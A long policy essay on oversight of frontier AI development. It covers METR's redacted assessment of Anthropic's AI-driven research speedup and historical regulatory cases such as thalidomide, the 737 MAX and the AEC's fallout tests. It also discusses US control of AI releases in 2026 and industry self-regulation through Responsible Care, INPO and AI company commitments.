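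METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was already at Anthropic, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps to build a better successor, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than regulators expect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models free of charge. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, details of training and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

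METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty was large:

- On an index combining many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
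- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.
- METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for computers. The staff were Hayek's "people on the spot", but they were not much help here because each could see only part of the process.

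Readers could not check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR could still say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

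Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster progress could worsen the danger METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Either motive would lead the company to remove the same information, so outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

### When the public version differs

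METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording made the speedup sound smaller than the private figures implied.

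Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Without that threshold, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times the earlier rate would hardly matter. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, read the public report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing a few days earlier, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

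In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, though it thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found the report's argument inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In METR's judgement, Anthropic was right about the level of risk both times, but its reasoning was much less safe to rely on than its conclusions.

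This somewhat supports relying on company disclosures when an evaluator can compare them with the private records and publish its disagreement. Anthropic knew that METR would read both versions of the August report, and it let the criticism appear. METR's findings are also more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much acceleration. But METR did not correct the August wording until November. By then, at the pace METR estimated, Anthropic had made as much progress as would previously have taken it about six months.

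METR also depended on the company it was judging. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR admitted it might lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. TEPCO's regulator did less about its own ties.

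The public can judge METR mainly by its reputation, interests and record, which are three of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposed a higher standard six weeks before METR's November report. Cotra accepted that outsiders would generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they should see enough evidence to reach their own view on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also let people identify evaluators who were careless or too friendly to the companies. METR's report did not meet that standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

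Hiring more evaluators would help only partly. Anthropic also works with the research organization SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and the companies that signed a White House accord in September promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. Several teams might catch one another's mistakes in analysis, but if they all worked from records that one company had selected, they would share any error in those records.

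Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but that it did not prevent Anthropic from showing the material to a committee in confidence.

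Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic says it worries that competitors will learn how to go faster, but letting a few legislators read the data under strict conditions would add little to that risk. Few members of parliament could interpret the data themselves, so they would need technical advisers who did not work for Anthropic or METR. Those advisers would still rely on Anthropic's records, but they could judge whether the evidence supported METR's estimate and whether the redactions were as necessary as Anthropic claims.

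## How governments and regulators have performed

A government may do the wrong thing even when it has all the evidence. Governments have restrained some dangerous technologies very well and others disgracefully. In two of the worst cases, the government that had promised to protect people from a technology was also developing it.

### The Soviet Union and the germ weapons ban

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a maker of medicines while developing weapons from plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

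Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was easy because the treaty provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Inside the Soviet Union, no newspaper, court or opposition party could raise the matter. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report that Soviet officials widely assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections Moscow had no good way to confirm that the US had given them up.

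On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek's second-hand account, workers had taken a clogged filter off an exhaust pipe, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed tainted meat and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes.

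The story about the meat convinced some well-informed foreigners, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 he took a team to Sverdlovsk to find out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team calculated that the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram. In May 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

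The Soviet government had the power to stop its biological weapons programme, and its scientists understood the danger as well as anyone, but it wanted the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still had some value, because British and American officials could use it to press Moscow to comply after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected in 1989. Yeltsin banned the work in 1992. It is hard to say how fully the military obeyed him, since Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

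### A regulator with bombs to test

The United States' nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), misled people despite the country's newspapers, courts and elections. From 1947 the AEC made and tested the country's nuclear weapons and was also responsible for protecting the public from the tests. In 1954 Congress told it to encourage private nuclear power and license the plants as well.

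Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. It took some precautions, such as waiting for the wind to blow away from Las Vegas, but this often sent the fallout over small towns in Utah. In a 1957 booklet the AEC told people living near the test site, "Your best action is not to be worried about fallout."

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) treated film manufacturers better than the families exposed to fallout from its tests. Fallout from an early Nevada test came down with the snow in Rochester, New York, where Kodak made film that radiation could ruin. Kodak could measure the fallout and afford to sue, and when it complained, the AEC agreed to tell the industry about future tests in advance. Cows were eating grass contaminated with radioactive iodine and children were drinking the milk, but the AEC gave no such warning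 to dairy farmers or parents, who could neither measure the fallout nor afford to sue. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that iodine from the Nevada tests might have caused between 10,000 and 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer.

Ranchers sued after about 4,400 of their sheep died in the spring of 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission blamed poor feeding and cold weather, and the ranchers lost. In 1982 the judge who had heard the case concluded that government officials had deceived his court and ordered a new trial, but an appeals court overruled him.

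The AEC was no more open about nuclear power. In 1965 its experts calculated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people. Such an accident was very unlikely, but the AEC feared how the public would react to the number and withheld the work until 1973, when lawyers threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. By then its own engineers were publicly doubting whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress broke up the AEC, assigning regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and weapons and research to another agency.

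Most officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission believed that its nuclear tests protected the country from the Soviet Union, and they may have been right. But they also had to judge whether the tests were safe enough, and stop them if they were not, which gave them a conflict of interest. Japan's nuclear safety agency had a similar conflict before the Fukushima accident.

### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, also had a duty to promote aviation until Congress removed that duty in 1996. The agency still became too dependent on Boeing.

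*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee, describes how Boeing put larger engines on an old design so that it could quickly offer a rival to a new Airbus. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so engineers added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aeroplane had two. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly.

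Boeing had promised airlines that 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the new model, and it would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aeroplane if they did. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show Boeing employees worrying that regulators might require more training if they considered MCAS a new function. The company later got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds.

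The FAA had too few engineers to check everything itself and had long let aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. By then, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who were approving their own employer's designs. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. Some of the employees who did this work knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong in a simulator, and that he had considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

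A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the software fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aeroplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. China and Europe grounded the aeroplane before the United States did.

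The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its leading Republicans did not endorse it. But the FAA itself produced the estimate of 15 crashes, and its response to that estimate is hard to defend, whatever one thinks of delegation in general. Officials knew by December 2018 that the aeroplane was dangerous, and passengers bore the risk while Boeing looked for a remedy.

### Thalidomide

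Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. The next month she received an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available without a prescription in West Germany. Kelsey thought the safety studies were poor and asked for better ones, although the application had looked like an easy case.

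A 1938 law barred Merrell from selling a new drug until it had given the FDA evidence of safety. Congress had passed the law after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 people, a disaster that Kelsey had helped investigate as a student. A serious weakness of the law was that a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. But each time Kelsey ruled the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days began again.

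In February 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing Merrell's application to sell thalidomide in the United States for the Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. She asked Merrell about it, and then asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell's staff contacted her or her superiors about 50 times and complained that she was unreasonable, but her superiors supported her. In November a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

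About 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects caused by thalidomide. West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, had perhaps 5,000 of them. At the same rate the United States would have had about 16,000, but the FDA counted 17. Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials, which the law allowed it to do without approval. In October 1962 Congress tightened the rules on trials and abolished the automatic approval of new drugs.

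To withhold approval of thalidomide, Frances Kelsey of the FDA only had to notice that Merrell, the company seeking approval, had not shown the drug to be safe, which is much easier than proving that it is dangerous. She did not foresee the birth defects, at least at first. The FAA had a similar power over the 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the review to Boeing's employees. Kelsey, by contrast, worked for the government, read the evidence herself and could get information from foreign journals that Merrell did not control.

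### Disasters that never happened

Most regulatory successes are invisible because the harm they prevent never happens. Kelsey became famous because Americans could see from the birth defects in West Germany what she had spared them. If every country had refused thalidomide, hardly anyone would know her name, and economists might cite the drug as a harmless sedative that regulators had kept from the public.

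Regulators' failures lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, while their successes get less attention. Suppose regulators prevent 95 of 100 potential disasters. People will probably hear about all five failures, and perhaps about one success. Failures will then make up five of the six well-known cases, or 83 per cent, even though the regulators succeeded 95 per cent of the time. A list of scandals can therefore help explain how regulators fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

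The record is also biased because some failures stay secret, as Sverdlovsk nearly did, and because the harm from excessive caution is hard to see. Someone who dies waiting for a good drug rarely knows that a regulator delayed it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Other economists disputed his methods, but Kelsey's success does not show that delay always does more good than harm.

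Accident rates are better evidence than famous cases because they also cover years when little went wrong. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack was about 1 in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, the risk was 1 in 13.7 million, lower by a factor of 39.

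Regulators don't deserve all the credit for safer flying, since engines and weather radar improved and airlines had their own reasons to prevent crashes. But the death rate per boarding was more than 30 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest group, although airlines in both fly many of the same aircraft models. Much of the difference must come from training, maintenance, airports and the authorities that oversee them. Regulators also forced some improvements. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, the FAA required large passenger jets to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

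American air safety also has an unusual division of labour. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but it cannot write rules. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, partly so that investigators could criticise the FAA when it was at fault.

### Who owns the regulator?

The FAA's closeness to Boeing fits the economist George Stigler's argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, fix its prices, hold back substitutes and keep out new competitors. The industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. Customers seldom find it worth fighting back because each of them loses little, which is also why taxpayers put up with farm subsidies.

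One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where lorries threatened the railways less because the railways mostly carried goods over long distances.

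Stigler's theory works best for rules about prices and competitors. In the MAX case Boeing gained from weak rules, and the FAA's strictness towards aircraft makers had helped to make flying safe. It is also easy to see capture everywhere, since almost any decision pleases some company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

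1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
2. that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry intended the change and did something that plausibly helped to cause it.

The FAA's conduct easily meets the first condition, since the public wanted safe aeroplanes. It probably meets the second, because the House committee found several cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The third is less certain. Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, but the law they won in 2018 came after the FAA had certified the MAX. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which suggests that it did not fully control the agency, though a jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

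Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulator still does more good than harm. If the FAA was captured at all, the capture was weak, and abolishing the agency would have been a terrible response to the crashes.

The US Atomic Energy Commission does not fit the theory of regulatory capture well. There was hardly a nuclear power industry in the early 1950s, and the fallout came from the government's own bombs. The Soviet programme had no regulator to capture. People who worry only about companies corrupting officials could therefore miss the danger from officials who want the technology for themselves.

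### American control of AI releases in 2026

The American government began deciding who could use the most advanced AI models without a formal licensing system. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were advanced enough for the order to cover. Developers could voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

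Ten days later, Anthropic received a directive under export control law barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched days before. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

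The report that alarmed officials came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). By 27 June, the Commerce Secretary had let some approved defenders use Mythos 5 again (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

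OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of customers at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that OpenAI released the model widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model without the government's confidence.

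The government finished its voluntary framework around the start of August and kept it secret. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were (Fortune, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, and would release none of them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It cited a draft executive order as the legal authority for the framework, but withheld that order as well.

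### Restraint, arbitrary power or both?

The June directive was an act of restraint, and it may have done some good. Officials acted quickly when they heard of a possible danger, and Anthropic improved its safeguards before Fable 5 returned. The company had an interest in calling the danger minor, but if other public models could do the same things, as it said, withdrawing these two models protected people very little.

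It was also arbitrary in that the government gave no detailed reasons in its letter, followed no published standard, and used a law about exports to remove a product from the American market. Kelsey also kept a product from the public, but she worked under a statute that applied to every drug company, told Merrell what was missing, and acted before the drug went on sale. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

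Some critics suspect that the directive was retaliation. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the directive mainly as another attempt to hurt the company. The timing fits that reading, but officials may simply have taken Amazon's report seriously. They also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no such quarrel, and restored Anthropic's models within three weeks. The evidence for retaliation seems fairly weak, but outsiders would have much the same evidence if the suspicion were true.

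Pettit's idea of domination is useful here, because a company that depends on an official's goodwill may become reluctant to criticize him, even if he never acts against it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but points out that under secret rules a president could name his own party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that the voluntary scheme is really involuntary. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from left and right have asked the White House to publish the scheme.

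CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. That denial makes the power harder to challenge, because a company can appeal against the refusal of a licence but would find it difficult to appeal against a request. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt at compulsory licensing without a basis in statute. Courts may never hear such a case if companies find it easier to comply.

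Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the tests could show attackers which abilities to look for, and the list of trusted partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists. But, as with nuclear weapons, the public could safely know more about who makes decisions and how. This includes what legal power the government relies on, how it chooses partners and how a company can object. Several senators made a similar distinction in a letter asking for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). In another letter, Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that the government's AI testing centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (U.S. Senate, 2026). If those reports are right, the public is losing a source of evidence while the government's power over AI is growing.

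### What the successes had in common

All these governments had enough power to stop the danger, but they differed in what they wanted, where they got their information and who could find them out.

| Case | Stake in the technology | Main source of evidence | Who could expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | The state wanted the weapons | Its own laboratories | Almost nobody until people defected |
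| AEC and fallout | It ran the tests | Its own scientists | Ranchers and journalists, against official secrecy |
| FAA and the 737 MAX | No formal duty to promote it, but close ties to Boeing | Mostly Boeing | Crash investigators and Congress, after people had died |
| FDA and thalidomide | None | The company and foreign doctors | Doctors and researchers in other countries |
| US control of AI releases | Wants American dominance in AI | Companies and classified tests | Companies that fear retaliation, and courts if someone sues |

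Frances Kelsey at the FDA had no stake in thalidomide's success, and she could check Merrell's claims against what doctors abroad had seen. Formal separation was not enough at the FAA, which still had to rely on engineers employed by the company it regulated. The AEC had excellent engineers of its own, but they worked for an agency that needed nuclear tests to continue. Secrecy made both the dependence on industry and the conflict of interest worse, and in the Soviet case it left almost no chance to correct mistakes.

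It also matters who has to wait while the evidence is uncertain. Merrell had to wait to sell thalidomide while Kelsey asked questions, whereas passengers kept flying on the MAX while Boeing rewrote its software. By this standard the American government did well in June 2026, because Anthropic had to wait. But a government can also punish developers by making them wait, so they need to know what evidence would satisfy the regulator and be able to appeal to someone else if it keeps refusing.

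These lessons come from a handful of cases, most of them famous because something went badly wrong. Air safety is a useful test because it covers millions of uneventful flights. It has most of the features that helped Kelsey, and it also has investigators who can criticize the regulator. The American system for AI has few of these features so far. In the June order, Trump praised the country's "global AI dominance" and made the promotion of AI innovation and security a single policy, which gives his officials the same two jobs that Congress took from the AEC in 1974.

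## How companies and professions have performed

A company that polices itself has a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it profits from a technology and also decides whether it is safe. Two American industries tried to manage this conflict after famous accidents. Chemical companies wrote a code of conduct and mostly trusted one another to follow it, while nuclear operators inspected one another's plants.

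### A code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for other companies' accidents. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

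The codes covered procedures rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could do this by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. One of the association's board members called this arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

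In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the management scholars King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. American law had required many factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, and King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and type.

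Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster than non-members afterwards. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. This stricter test, however, relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the study period. The evidence that membership did harm is therefore weak, but the data show no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement even though non-members had improved as much.

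King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a smoke screen, letting careless companies look like careful ones by joining. They also point out that the members were protecting a shared reputation rather than a shared resource. The herders Ostrom studied lost grass when a neighbour grazed too many cows, whereas a chemical company lost only public goodwill when another company polluted. A trade association can try to win back goodwill without reducing pollution.

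The study measured only emissions, so members may have done better at preventing accidents or preparing for emergencies. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a new management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had credited the research with helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. He and Lenox could do that research only because the law required factories to publish their emissions.

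### Why nuclear operators inspected one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged INPO a surprising success. His title refers to how each company's future depended on the least careful operator, since one more serious accident could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

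A shared fate gives companies a reason to police one another, but it may not be enough to make them spend money on their own plants. Suppose an accident anywhere would cost each of 26 companies $1 billion, and a $15 million safeguard would cut the chance of an accident at one plant by 1 percentage point. The safeguard would be worth $260 million to the industry but only $10 million to the company paying for it, so that company would refuse unless somebody pressed it. If an insurer charged $6 million less to cover a plant with the safeguard, the company would buy it.

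In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described several ways that INPO put pressure on operators. INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

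INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives privately and read out all the grades. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. The companies' mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged badly rated plants more. The insurer's board would probably have considered ending coverage for any company that left INPO.

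The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed INPO's peer pressure with the power to close plants. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held more inspections and meetings, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to close in 1987. When the company proposed a plan for restarting, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, but it worked once the company needed the NRC's approval to reopen the plant.

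American plants became more reliable over the following decades, with fewer emergency shutdowns and much lower radiation exposure for workers. How much of this INPO caused is hard to tell, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage. The evidence that INPO succeeded is less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed, but still fairly persuasive.

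INPO also had advantages that few industries share. It dealt with a small number of companies, which mostly sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so an engineer could explain a mistake to another company without helping a competitor take customers. INPO kept its reports from the public so that plant staff would speak freely. This secrecy was tolerable mainly because INPO told the NRC about serious problems.

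### OpenAI's board, November 2023

OpenAI's founders tried to build a check into the company. A nonprofit's board controlled the business, and its main duty under the company's charter was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's approximately 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Many employees stood to lose money because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about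 $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

OpenAI's board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But most of the company's value came from its staff, who could move to Microsoft almost at once and have the same leader and plenty of computing power there. By contrast, the managers of Peach Bottom could not have taken their reactor to a competitor. Hume argued similarly about the House of Commons that what people stand to gain can matter more than what the law lets them do.

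Accounts differ on whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the dismissal had come from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If her account is accurate, the directors lacked the information to supervise Altman, as well as the support to remove him. They also weakened their position by explaining so little, because employees could not tell whether the dismissal was justified.

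### Scoring the promises

In July 2023, a few months before the crisis, OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

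The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. Companies were most likely to have kept promises that required little of them or helped sell their products.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
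| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test models for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, which thieves could copy. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17 per cent. (The study also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right. No company scored above two thirds, so the five that scored anything could have raised the average to at most 21 per cent.)

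A low score may mean only that a company kept quiet. Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as a failure, although the companies had promised to publish only some of this information and had good reason not to describe their security in detail. High scores can also mislead, since several companies received full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they did not make any. The researchers also could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did, since companies might have done the same without them. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members using figures that companies had to report by law to a register of toxic releases, but AI has no equivalent register.

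Later scorecards have been harsher. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asks outside experts to grade the companies for its *AI Safety Index*. Fortune (2025) reported that few of the eight companies' grades in the December 2025 edition rose above a C. For the July 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C− on preparing for threats to human existence.

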